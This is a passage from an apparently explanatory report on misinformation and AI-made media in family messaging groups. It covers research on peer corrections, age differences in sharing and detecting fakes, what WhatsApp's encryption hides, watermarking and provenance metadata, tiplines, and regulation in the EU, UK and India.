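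Their later experiment had less encouraging results. In 2021, Chauchard and Badrinathan showed 1,600 Hindu adults either similar conversations or a chat about a neutral topic such as sports, then asked them to sort true headlines from false ones. A plain correction helped them judge conspiracy theories about Covid but had no reliable effect on medical falsehoods such as miracle cures, which often draw on much older beliefs. Corrections that quoted Hindu scripture on the value of truth worked better on the conspiracy theories. For the medical claims, a correction worked better than the neutral chat only when it also appealed to the norms of a group with a Hindu or party name, and even then it was not significantly better than a plain correction.

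The effects were smaller still on Facebook. Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 1,000 people each in the UK, Brazil and India real posts about Covid. Some participants saw a short comment from another user under four of the six false posts, with or without a link to a news organisation's fact-check. They rated each post's accuracy, and their willingness to share it, from 0 to 3. The comments changed the average ratings of false posts by these amounts:

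| Country | Accuracy, comment only | Accuracy, comment with link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

Only the two Indian results for comments with links were statistically significant. British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so a comment could do little to reduce their belief. The posts were public and the commenters were strangers, so the results don't transfer directly to a family chat, but they are a reason not to expect too much from a single reply saying "that's not true".

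The participants in all these experiments had seen a false claim but had not posted it. The interviews are about people who did post false claims, and the conversations with them mostly went badly. A friend told Georgios that a nurse had known a stranger's name, and said this proved that the vaccine contained a tracking chip. Georgios replied, "You've lost it!" The friend said he had to go. They still chat often, but never about vaccines. Rob, 68, has learned to send a link to a factual page and avoid calling anyone stupid, because people stop listening after that.

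So the niece's remark about the waves may do little for her uncle but more for the aunt, who hasn't yet forwarded the ship to her old school class. That is a reason to make the remark in the group. A private message to the uncle, which Sandra would send, is kinder, but the aunt won't see it.

### The least likely correctors, and the most effective?

These findings give less support than they seem to for either part of the argument that the people best placed to correct a falsehood are also the least willing to do it.

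Silence is also common among people who aren't close. *Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021), a study of public WhatsApp groups, found that members who realised a story was fake mostly neither confronted the sender nor told the group's administrator. The Shorenstein Center team interviewed 60 people in India and Nigeria, and most said they would correct only close friends because it was not "their place" to correct anyone else. The team found only four people who routinely corrected others: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor. People may therefore be more willing to correct an equal they are close to, and less willing to correct someone older or more senior, as some Nigerian interviewees said. Nearly everyone seems more reluctant to correct someone in front of others.

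The evidence shows that close ties help corrections spread, but not that relatives change more minds than acquaintances who say the same thing. Even if relatives were twice as persuasive, they would change no more minds overall if they were half as likely to speak up.

There were one or two corrections for 275 false messages, so increasing the number of corrections matters more than improving their quality. Badrinathan and Chauchard similarly suggested in *Fake news is here to stay*, an article for ThePrint, that corrections may need to be frequent more than sophisticated. They proposed that messaging apps add a simple button for expressing doubt.

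### Saying "this is not real" without proof

Someone who corrects a cheapfake can often prove the point, because the old flood video exists somewhere with its original date and a reverse image search may find it. A newly generated video of a ship has no original to find, so the niece has only her sense that the waves look wrong. She could send the video to a tipline, but Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, found that fact-checkers generally needed a couple of days for a new claim. By then the school class will have moved on to something else.

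The Indian experiments offer her some hope, because a bare expression of doubt worked about as well as a sourced one in most cases. But those participants were judging claims such as a cow-urine cure for cancer, which some of them may already have half doubted. A bare remark might have less effect on a video, which looks like direct evidence, or it might have more, now that people know AI can make such videos and "that's AI" is a complete explanation. These experiments can't settle which, because even the two published in 2025 used data from 2021, before convincing AI video was cheap.

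An unsupported remark can also cast doubt on a genuine video. Badrinathan and Chauchard warned that expressing doubt may lower belief in true stories, and that political actors have reasons to "correct" the truth. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron describe a related problem, which they call the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake. Altay and colleagues found that correcting false posts left belief in true posts unchanged, but this is only mildly reassuring because no commenter in their experiment challenged a true post. In Chauchard and Badrinathan's experiment, the benefit of a plain correction was no longer statistically significant when they measured discernment, the ability to tell true stories from false ones.

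Uncertainty probably makes silence more tempting as well. Bella kept quiet partly because she wasn't sure of her facts, though she could have looked up facts about vaccines. The niece may not be able to check whether the ship is fake, and if she calls it a fake and it turns out that people drowned, her family will remember it for a long time. She does have one advantage, because being fooled by a good AI fake is no disgrace. She can start with "I nearly believed it too", which is kinder than anything Georgios tried and may also be true.

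She could also ask her uncle, in the group, where the video came from. She doesn't need proof to ask, and the question does little harm if the video is genuine. If he remembers the account, everyone in the chat can look at its other uploads. If he doesn't know, the aunt may hesitate to forward it.

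## Age and the sharing of false and AI-made content

Four things can vary separately among older people: how many false items they come across (exposure), how readily they believe them, how well they tell them from true ones (discernment) and how many they pass on. For example, someone who dismisses everything believes few fakes but has no discernment, and someone who spots every fake may still forward one as a joke. The familiar stereotype of the gullible older relative mixes up these four things. The ship example fits that stereotype, since an uncle forwards the fake and his niece spots it.

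### What older users did in 2016

The best-known evidence for the stereotype concerns sharing and dates from the 2016 presidential campaign. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) linked a survey to the Facebook profiles of 1,191 consenting Americans and counted the links each person had posted to fake news sites during the campaign. People over 65 posted an average of 0.75 such links, compared with 0.26 for the next-oldest group. After adjusting for ideology, education and the total number of links a person posted, the researchers estimated that people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake news links as the youngest group.

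People still quote the "seven times" figure from Guess and colleagues, as CU Boulder did in *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025), but it is imprecise. Their standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.5 to 29 times, and the ratio fell to between three and four when they used a different list of fake news sites. The average also depends on a few people, since 91.5% of the sample shared no links to these sites and only four people shared more than ten.

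Guess and colleagues could not see what appeared in anyone's feed, so older users may have shared more because they saw more. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) estimated exposure in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*. They matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and sampled posts from the accounts each person followed. Excluding the most extreme users, age was one of the two strongest predictors of how much of a person's political feed came from fake news sources. Older people were also more likely to share links to these sources, but that effect was small.

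Sharing was even more concentrated on Twitter than on Facebook. About 16 people, or 0.1% of the accounts, made nearly 80% of the shares from fake news sources. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, found much the same in the 2020 election with a far larger panel of 664,391 voters, in which 2,107 people did 80% of the fake news sharing. Their average age was 58, 17 years above the panel's average, and 59% were women. They seem to have done most of it by hand, pressing the retweet button repeatedly. These results describe a small number of very active people who are older than average, and reveal little about a typical older relative. Ben Lyons, a communications researcher at the University of Utah, makes a similar point in Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026), where he says that older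 adults are more likely to share misinformation but that only a small proportion of them do.

### What older people believe

The pattern is different in studies of belief. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether headlines were true or false. Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The effect of age on discernment was 0.38, compared with 0.66 for analytical thinking; the average participant's discernment was 1.19. Older participants were also more inclined to answer "false" whatever the headline, so they did better on false news than on true news.

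Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* cites comparisons of online and offline studies suggesting that the difference may be slight. Even so, older people who sign up to judge headlines for a few dollars are probably not the relatives people have in mind when they worry about the family chat.

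Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024), in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news*, measured judgement and behaviour in the same people. They used three nationally representative surveys from 2018, with 9,944 respondents, and had web-tracking data for about 4,500 of them. People over 60 were 5 percentage points more likely than people under 30 to visit a dubious news site. On a four-point accuracy scale, the older group rated both false and mainstream headlines 0.16 points lower than the younger group did. Older people were thus more sceptical of both kinds of headline, but the two groups were almost equally good at telling them apart.

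Older people may be worse than others at judging health claims. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* describes another study by Lyons and colleagues, of more than 1,000 people, in which the over-60s visited more misleading health websites and had the most trouble judging claims about the causes of cancer. Most of the evidence that older people judge claims as well as anyone else comes from studies of political headlines, but many of the rumours that researchers have described in family chats were about vaccines and cures.

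### How both results can be true

People can share more false news without having worse judgement if they see more of it. Suppose that a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old each share one in twenty of the false stories they see (the numbers are invented). If the 70-year-old follows politics closely and sees 40 a month while the 25-year-old sees 10, the older person will share an average of two a month and the younger person half of one, a fourfold difference.

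The two kinds of study also measure different things. Researchers studying Facebook and Twitter counted links to listed websites, many of which publish slanted stories as well as invented ones. Survey researchers mostly used headlines that fact-checkers had found to be false. When Lyons and colleagues added "hyperpartisan" headlines, which were slanted and often misleading but based on real events, people over 60 were worse than people under 30 at telling them from mainstream news, by 0.17 on the four-point scale.

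Survey designs may also make older people look more discerning than they are. Experimenters usually show equal numbers of false stories favouring each party, but most dubious political content online in the US leans right. An older Republican who rejects every false story favouring the Democrats scores high for discernment, though he may just be loyal to his party. Outside the experiment he would meet few such stories and many that favour Republicans. Lyons discussed this problem at a conference in June 2026, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information*.

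Not all studies find that older people share more. In surveys in Germany and the UK, *Ability of detecting and willingness to share fake news* found that younger respondents shared fake news more often. In one of the studies in *Individual differences in sharing false political information on social media*, older people were more willing to share false political stories, but the effect was tiny (a standardised coefficient of 0.08 at most). Asking people about sharing is also a poor substitute for observing it. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, on vaccine rumours in six countries in sub-Saharan Africa, found that far fewer people shared a false article than had said they intended to. The American field studies are therefore better evidence about sharing, but they cover only two elections and two platforms.

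### Why older people might share more

The usual explanation is that older people lack digital skills. Lyons agrees that digital literacy falls with age, though he finds that news literacy, meaning an understanding of how journalists produce news, rises. If poor skills were the main problem, teaching those skills should help older people most. Lyons and colleagues could test this because a random half of respondents in one survey had read ten tips for spotting false news, such as checking the web address and the date. The tips improved discernment overall, by 0.13 on the four-point scale, but helped people over 60 no more than people under 30. This is only moderately strong evidence against the explanation, since ten tips can't teach someone to navigate an unfamiliar app.

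A second explanation is memory. People tend to believe a statement more after seeing it before, and they may rely more on familiarity as they age. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* tested this with the same three surveys, in which people rated some headlines twice, a couple of weeks apart. Seeing a false headline once before raised its average rating from 1.83 to 1.98 among people over 60, and from 2.04 to 2.09 among people under 30. Repetition had about three times the effect on the older group, but they still believed the repeated headlines less than the younger group believed new ones. Receiving a clip from three relatives in a week would presumably have more effect than seeing one headline a fortnight earlier, but the surveys didn't test this.

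Partisanship is the best-supported explanation for the age differences. For *The age of misinformation*, Ramos and Van Boven (2026) showed political headlines to 697 people in Brazil and 1,716 in the US around the 2022 elections. Age did not reliably predict how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, either in what they believed or in what they said they would share. But older people more strongly favoured stories that suited their own side, such as a false report that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. The pattern remained after controlling for income and education, and it held in Brazil, which has about 30 parties. Lyons and colleagues likewise found that agreeing with a headline's politics increased belief in it more among people over 60 than among people under 30.

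The fourth explanation is that older people share for social reasons. It matters most for families but has the least evidence. Lyons, in a talk abstract listed on Bay Area Science, attributes some of the sharing to older adults' "smaller, more like-minded social networks", where passing on a story that everyone agrees with brings approval. Guess and colleagues suggested that people with weaker digital skills might rely more on who had endorsed a story. An ethnographic study of older Brazilians, posted online by the media researchers' association IAMCR (2021), found that social inequality influenced what people shared regardless of age, and warned that blaming age feeds prejudice against older people. None of these sources measures how much of the age gap social motives explain.

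It also matters whether these causes come with age or belong to a generation. Today's 66-year-olds were 56 during the 2016 election. If older users shared more because they had come late to the internet, the gap should shrink as people with decades of experience online retire. If partisanship hardens over a lifetime, as Lyons and colleagues argue, each generation will go through the same change. Repeating the Facebook study today would help distinguish between these explanations, although half of the Facebook users in the original sample declined to share their data even then.

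### Recognising AI-made pictures, voices and video

Older people's knowledge of the news does little to help them spot a synthetic portrait, because a portrait makes no claim they can check against what they know. Most of the evidence on such images fits the stereotype that older people are easier to fool. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a web experiment, run from August 2025 to January 2026, in which 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits. Some were real photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85%. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. On computers, it fell by 0.23 points a year, or about 9 points over the same span.

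Participants chose their own devices, so the phone may not be the cause of older phone users' lower scores. Older people who take an online test at a computer may have more practice with computers, and the sample included few of them. Still, people read most family messages on phones, and a small screen can blur the skin and hair texture that high scorers reported looking at. Experience seems to matter too. People who used AI more and felt more confident about spotting it scored higher, and these two factors statistically accounted for about a fifth of the age effect on phones. Among phone users, women scored about 8 points lower than men in their fifties and 16 points lower in their sixties, with no clear gap at younger ages.

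*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which compares people with AI models, apparently reanalyses the same answers. On its measure of sensitivity, where zero means guessing, the average was 2.33 for people in their twenties, 1.76 for those in their forties and 0.87 for those in their sixties. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, 2.33 corresponds to about 88% correct and 0.87 to about 67%. No age group leaned noticeably towards "real" or "AI", so the older participants weren't more trusting than the younger ones. They made more mistakes of both kinds, and were about as likely to dismiss a genuine portrait as to accept a fake.

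In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find more trust among older adults. In a brain scanner, 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 rated how real faces looked. Both groups rated the fake faces as more real than the photographs, and the difference was larger in the older group. The two experiments differ in many ways that could explain the disagreement. Washburn and colleagues used an older type of generator but removed any faces with visible flaws, and they gave participants only three seconds to view and rate each face. Their older participants were healthy and had more years of education than the younger group, so a lack of schooling can't explain the age difference.

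Younger people's advantage in spotting fakes also depends on how convincing the fakes are. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on carefully chosen Midjourney images, and they were right 54% of the time. He did not report results by age, but an average so close to guessing leaves little room for any age group to be far ahead. If generators keep improving and their images stop looking odd, the age gap in detection should close because younger people get worse.

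The evidence on voices is thinner. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites an experiment in which people aged 54 to 72 were more likely than people aged 20 to 38 to rate synthetic voices as sounding human. It also cites one in which older German speakers were worse at detecting AI-made audio. These results are worrying because some scam callers use a cloned voice to beg a parent for money. However, an ordinary synthetic voice isn't a copy of the listener's own child. Parents may be better at noticing that something is off about their child's voice than about a stranger's, or worse because they are frightened.

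Research on video is the most relevant to the example of the sinking ship. Washburn and colleagues cite one study in which older adults had more difficulty detecting AI-made videos, but also an overview that found no consistent relationship between age and detection. Most of the studies in that overview were not designed to compare age groups, and some included few older people. Washburn and colleagues also cite a survey in which 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. People who don't know that AI can make a convincing video of a sinking ship have little reason to check one for flaws, even if they could spot them.

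These experiments tested whether people could recognise AI-made media, not whether they would share it. Recognition may matter less than it seems, since the older viewers of China's synthetic grandchildren knew what they were watching and enjoyed it anyway. People who are fooled by a picture may also have no wish to share it. An experiment could show people of different ages the same AI-made clips, asking some whether each clip is real and others whether they would forward it. Comparing the answers would separate sharing by people who are fooled from sharing by people who don't care whether a clip is real.

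### From public feeds to the family chat

The well-known results on age and sharing come from public or semi-public platforms. Researchers counted posts to people's own timelines on Facebook and public posts on Twitter. The age differences they found may not hold in a small family chat, and some of the proposed causes are reasons to think they won't.

Partisanship would lead an older relative to forward a flattering story about his party's candidate, but not a post about a sinking ship. If partisanship is the main reason older people shared more fake news in 2016, age should make little difference to who forwards nonpolitical posts, such as those about the ship, an AI-made kitten or a miracle cure. On Twitter, older users also saw more fake news, partly because of the accounts they followed, whereas a family group delivers the same message to every member. Members' exposure differs only in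 what reaches them from elsewhere, such as from an uncle's old workmates or a niece's video app.

The private chats researchers have studied do not prove that sharing false messages is a problem particular to older people. Garimella and colleagues found 275 false messages in groups that came largely from young village men and university students. They did not collect a matching set of groups from older people, so their findings can't show that young people share more.

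A better comparison would include people of all ages. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) used messages donated from 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where surveyors had recruited 3,500 people to match each village's mix of ages, castes and religions. But half of these groups had more than 100 members, so few of them can have been family chats. The surveyors also took only the groups that participants were comfortable sharing, which may have excluded those in which families talk about illness and money.

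Family groups on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, would be a good place to test the stereotype, since parents, children and grandparents often share one. Researchers would need to know each member's age, how many false items each one received from outside, and how many of those each one passed on to the family. Without knowing how many each person received, they couldn't tell whether a grandfather who shares many false items is careless or is careful but receives far more of them. They should also record which way messages travel between generations, since Renée got the conspiracy theory about overpriced cabinets from her son.

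## What encryption hides from platforms, fact-checkers and regulators

Researchers who want to know what a WeChat family group receives could in principle ask Tencent, which runs the app, because WeChat does not use end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp could not provide the messages, because its end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading what a family sends, whether that is medical news or an uncle's video of a sinking ship.

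### What WhatsApp learns when the uncle sends the video

When the uncle picks the video from his phone's gallery, the app compresses it and encrypts it with a random key. It uploads the encrypted file to WhatsApp's servers and sends the family group a short encrypted message with the key and the file's location. Each relative's phone then downloads the file and decrypts it. WhatsApp explains that all the encryption and decryption happens on the phones. A lawsuit has alleged that the app lacks this encryption. Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* calls this a "pretty wild allegation".

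The servers need some information to deliver the video. WhatsApp knows a group's name, description and profile picture and its members' phone numbers, and it estimates each user's rough location from their internet address. It says that it keeps no logs of who messages whom, but that it can see this once it has identified a case of abuse. Sending patterns are enough to catch some abusers. A number that sends 1,000 messages a minute probably belongs to a spammer, and WhatsApp can ban it without reading any messages. But these patterns don't distinguish an uncle who sends an AI-generated video to thirteen relatives from one who sends them a genuine video.

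Forwarding leaves another trace. Asia Times noted that forwarding a large attachment is much quicker than uploading it again, which suggests that the phone reuses the encrypted copy already on the server. WhatsApp's privacy policy also allows it to keep a popular photo or video on its servers for longer. The company may therefore be able to tell that thousands of people are downloading the same encrypted file, but not that the file shows a ship. If someone saves the video and uploads it again, the new copy has a new key and looks unrelated to the old one.

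Users can also share messages with the company themselves. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, reporting a sender or group sends the company the last five messages received from them, with their times and types. On Messenger, Meta reviews up to 30 recent messages, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. The niece could report her uncle without his finding out, but if he has since sent five photos of his garden, WhatsApp won't receive the ship video. If she reports the family group, the app removes her from it, and the administrator has to invite her back. She could instead ask Meta AI, the chatbot inside WhatsApp, whether the video is real, but Meta receives whatever people send to the chatbot.

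### Which tools still work

A company that runs a public feed has several ways to deal with a fake. End-to-end encryption removes some of them and moves others to the phone:

| Tool | On a public feed | In an end-to-end encrypted chat |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company scans uploads | The company can't scan, but software on the phone could |
| AI label | The company or the poster adds it | The app could add it if the file still carries a readable mark |
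| Removal | The company deletes the post for everyone | The company can't find the copies, but can ban accounts and groups |
| Reduced ranking | The company shows the post to fewer people | There is no ranking, but the app can limit forwarding |
| Fact-check | The company or other users attach it to the post | A tipline answers whoever asked |

People in the chat also have some control. The uncle or the group's administrator can delete his message for everyone soon after he sends it, but neither can delete the copy that the aunt has forwarded to her school class.

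How much the family loses depends on how well these tools work in public, and they often work badly. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise the same images. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its outside fact-checkers with notes written by users, starting in the United States.

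Telegram is a useful comparison because it can read its ordinary chats, including groups of up to 200,000 members. If it leaves a fake unlabelled in one of these chats, encryption isn't the reason.

### What happens to the marks inside the file

Provenance data travels with the file, so it could help a family without anyone outside reading its messages. The two main kinds are signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, listing for example which AI tool made it and when. A coalition of technology and media companies developed the leading standard, C2PA. A cryptographic signature reveals any change to the record, but someone can still delete the whole record. A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself that software can detect but people can't see.

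The ship video could lose its signed metadata before it reached the family. In January 2026 a writer for The Decoder tested a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the Sora site's download button kept the metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's watermark, notes that metadata often disappears by accident.

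WhatsApp probably removes any C2PA record still attached to a file. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* lists it among the services that routinely strip these records, along with all other embedded metadata, when they process uploads. However, *How Photo Metadata Survives in WhatsApp, Telegram, and Signal* reports that a photo sent as a document arrives byte-for-byte identical to the original, so a C2PA record should survive too. Few relatives send videos as documents, though. Both sources are company blogs, which are weaker evidence than a published test of AI-made videos sent through WhatsApp. Stripping metadata also protects privacy, since ordinary photo metadata can include the exact place where someone took the picture.

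Even on the open web, signed metadata is rare. IPTC's monitoring tool had analysed 6,845 images by mid-2026 and found a C2PA record in 15 of them (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. The share may rise, because Adobe now attaches these records automatically when customers use its generative AI tools, and says that new laws prevent customers from turning this off for some content. But for now, the niece can't tell from a missing record whether the ship is real. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, a 2025 study of marking practices, concludes that metadata is mainly useful for showing that something is authentic, since anyone can strip it from a fake.

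*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that C2PA depends on a stable, centralised environment in which many services preserve the records and can read them. A family that gets its videos from five different apps is far from having that. Messaging apps would also have to show people the records. Ammon News' *Google Messages could soon get a sniffer tool* reports that Google is developing a way for users of its Messages app to check whether a photo in a chat is AI-made, but the feature was not yet live when the article appeared.

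Watermarks survive compression much better. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested PixelSeal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in an image. After the researchers compressed marked images heavily, much as platforms compress uploads, the software recovered nearly as many bits as before. Heavy visual noise cut the share of correct bits to between 61% and 74%, but the researchers still counted every image as marked.

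An unmarked image can reach 61%, the lowest of those figures, by chance. If it gives the right answer for each bit half the time, it will average 128 correct bits out of 256, and about one in several thousand such images will reach 61%. That error rate is low enough for a relative checking one picture, but an app scanning a billion pictures a day at that threshold would wrongly flag more than 100,000 of them.

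In a real case from 2026, Google's SynthID watermark was also still detectable in a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell that had spread across several platforms, partly as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Both examples concern still images, and video compression may do more damage because it also discards detail between frames. Watermarks can also reveal only fakes from generators that add them. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, but someone who wants to deceive people can choose another generator.

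### Checking messages on the phone

The relatives' phones hold the decrypted video, so software on them could check it without WhatsApp seeing anything. In 2020, Julio Reis and colleagues proposed a system that works like anti-virus software. Fact-checkers would publish a list of digital fingerprints, short codes computed from images they have debunked. The phone would compute the same kind of code for each image that arrives and warn the user if it is on the list. Shahi and Hale suggest that WhatsApp let people choose to install such a checker, which could also compare the wording of text messages.

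The Forum on Information and Democracy, a non-profit that works with a partnership of 57 countries, concludes in *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026) that matching on the phone is compatible with end-to-end encryption as long as nobody outside the chat learns the result. But nobody has tested or deployed it for known disinformation, and the Forum warns that it might be intrusive or counterproductive.

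The privacy objection is to client-side scanning, in which the phone makes a similar comparison and reports any match to the company or the police. Messages are still encrypted in transit, but the phone passes on what some of them contain. The Forum also objects that the detection software flags many innocent messages and must be trained on sensitive data. WhatsApp says it has resisted governments' demands for client-side scanning and for "traceability", the ability to identify who first sent a message.

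The two designs differ mainly in where the result goes, so a government could ask a company to add reporting to software already on users' phones, or to add new entries to the list, such as an opposition party's videos. In Vaid (2025), *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?*, the computer scientist Kiran Garimella, whose team collected the donated chats from India, Indonesia and Colombia, warned that governments might use the amount of misinformation on WhatsApp as a reason to break its encryption. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed a draft law that would allow voluntary client-side scanning, though it targets child sexual abuse material, not fake videos.

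AI makes a list of fingerprints of known fakes less useful. The list can catch copies of a cheapfake that people have been sharing for years, but someone can use AI to generate a new video of a sinking ship in minutes, and its fingerprint won't be on the list. Phones could check for watermarks instead, but forgers would have the detector too and could keep altering a video until the warning stopped appearing.

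A simpler tool leaves the decision to the user. Garimella has proposed a button that runs a reverse image search, and WhatsApp has piloted an internet search for forwarded messages in a minority of the countries where it operates. The niece could send that one picture to a search engine while the rest of the chat stayed private. The search might find a fact-check or an earlier copy of the ship video.

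### How tiplines work, and what they miss

Tiplines also depend on users choosing to forward suspicious messages to fact-checkers. Software compares each message with claims the fact-checkers have already checked. It can do this by turning each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers even if the wording differs. If the software finds a match, the user gets the existing fact-check immediately. Otherwise, a person investigates the claim and the user gets the answer later.

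Shahi and Hale studied 580 text messages that 451 people sent to tiplines run by six fact-checking organisations between March and May 2021, around India's state elections. The average wait for a fact-check was 2.92 days. About 94% of claims took no more than four days, but a few took weeks.

The fact-checkers rated 105 claims false, 33 partly false and 58 true. The other 384 messages, about two thirds of the total, got no verdict, mostly because they were outside the fact-checkers' remit or too vague to check. One person asked for the capital of India, and another asked for somebody to please talk to them because the matter was serious. People seem to have treated the tiplines as a general helpline, which is understandable during a deadly wave of Covid, but it takes up fact-checkers' time.

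The study covered only text messages, which made up about 38% of what people sent. The rest was images, audio and video. An AI-made video has no original to find, so fact-checkers may need longer to check the sinking-ship video than these waiting times for text suggest.

India also has a tipline specifically for AI-made media, which opened in 2024. A WhatsApp spokesperson told Vaid that the company set it up with the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking organisations. WhatsApp's statement included no figures for how many videos people had sent in, how many were fake or how long people waited, so it is impossible to say how well the tipline works.

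Few people use tiplines. In a survey of more than 4,500 messaging app users in nine countries, reported in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Covert Campaigns* (2024), only 7% had ever contacted one, although 83.4% said they would find one useful. *Covert Campaigns* partly blames how awkward tiplines are to reach, and recommends that messaging apps verify them and make them easier to find. Even with those changes, fewer people will probably use tiplines than find them useful, because users have to remember them in the middle of a family conversation.

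Tiplines are one of the few ways researchers can see what circulates in encrypted chats. Earlier work that Shahi and Hale cite found false claims on WhatsApp during India's 2019 general election that weren't on Twitter. It also found that much of the material reached tiplines before it appeared in large public groups, so tiplines can serve as an early warning. But they don't show how far a video has spread, and they miss fakes that nobody doubts. If AI-made videos became more convincing, tips about them could fall even as more of them circulated.

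### What the law covers

Most disinformation laws do not cover private messages. The Forum received answers from 12 countries about their rules and found that the boundary between public and private communication was unclear in almost all of them. In Australia, for example, a binding online safety law covers illegal material on WhatsApp and iMessage, but the industry code on disinformation is voluntary and excludes most messaging services.

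The EU's Digital Services Act excludes communication between "a finite, that is to say not potentially unlimited, number" of people. That exclusion covers family groups and, as worded, appears to cover a WhatsApp group of 1,000 people too. The European Commission's designation of WhatsApp as a very large online platform in January 2026 therefore applies only to Channels, whose audience has no limit. Meta had until May to meet the extra obligations that come with the designation. It has also voluntarily signed up to the part of the EU's code of conduct on disinformation that deals with messaging apps.

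The UK's Online Safety Act is a partial exception. It treats messaging apps as "user-to-user services", so companies have to assess the risk of illegal content on them, reduce it and handle complaints, even when the messages are encrypted. Zuegel and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Disinformation on Private Messaging Platforms Requires New Regulatory Approach*, point out that the Act also covers foreign interference and false information that could cause physical or psychological harm, but leaves unclear how an encrypted service should comply. Sending a harmful false message is an offence only if the sender knows it is false and intends harm. An uncle who believes the ship is sinking and writes "Praying for them" has committed no offence, so WhatsApp has no illegal content to look for.

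Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, can also order a service to use approved technology to find terrorism or child sexual abuse material if it considers this necessary and proportionate. Privacy campaigners fear that this could lead to client-side scanning. The power does not cover AI-made disaster videos.

Some governments have tried to get around encryption by demanding data about messages instead of their content. A Brazilian bill would have made services retain such data, but its sponsors withdrew it after campaigners objected. India's 2021 internet rules require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message, and WhatsApp challenged them in court that year. Tracing the first sender of the ship video might lead police to the person who saved it from a public video app, who may not have made it.

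### Regulating features

The Forum proposes that governments regulate individual features of an app instead of classifying the whole service as public or private. A regulator would consider how many people can see a message, whether it is encrypted, whether outsiders can search for the group, who can join and how easily members can pass messages on. Channels would face strict rules, while one-to-one chats would face few. The Forum also wants governments not to impose any duty that would make end-to-end encryption impossible.

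One proposal is that WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber could each split into two apps, one with full encryption for private chats and the other for moderated channels and large groups. The company could read everything in the moderated app, so it could use all the tools available on a public feed.

This would have little direct effect on family groups, which the Forum wants to protect. The Forum's evidence comes mostly from groups of strangers. It cites one study that monitored 57 far-right groups on WhatsApp and Telegram in Brazil and another that mapped 37 public news groups in Lebanon. In the survey for *Covert Campaigns*, 52% of users said that political content from strangers on messaging apps had influenced their opinions. The Brazilian surveys also linked false beliefs to talking with strangers but not with family, so regulators may be right to start with large groups.

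Videos, however, move between features. A family group is small, encrypted, closed to outsiders and impossible to search for, so it counts as private on four of the Forum's five criteria, but any member can forward a video from it in seconds. Strict rules for channels could still help by stopping a fake before a follower forwards it to her family. Moving large groups out of encryption would also remove protection from the political activists and people in repressive countries who use them, and the Forum itself regards encryption as essential for these users.

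### Labelling rules after a private forward

Laws that require labels on AI-made media mostly apply when someone makes or publishes it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, requires companies that offer AI generators to add a machine-readable mark to their output. People who make deepfakes with AI must disclose it, unless they are using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A relative who only forwards a video has no duty under the article, and messaging apps don't have to preserve or display the mark. The Digital Services Act lists clear labels on deepfakes among the ways very large platforms can reduce risk, but on WhatsApp this applies only to Channels.

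India's internet rules, amended in February 2026, require services that generate AI media to label it and embed a lasting identifier. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is AI-made and use technical means to check the answers. WhatsApp could do both on Channels. In an encrypted chat, the app could ask the sender, but the company couldn't check the answer without some form of scanning on the sender's phone.

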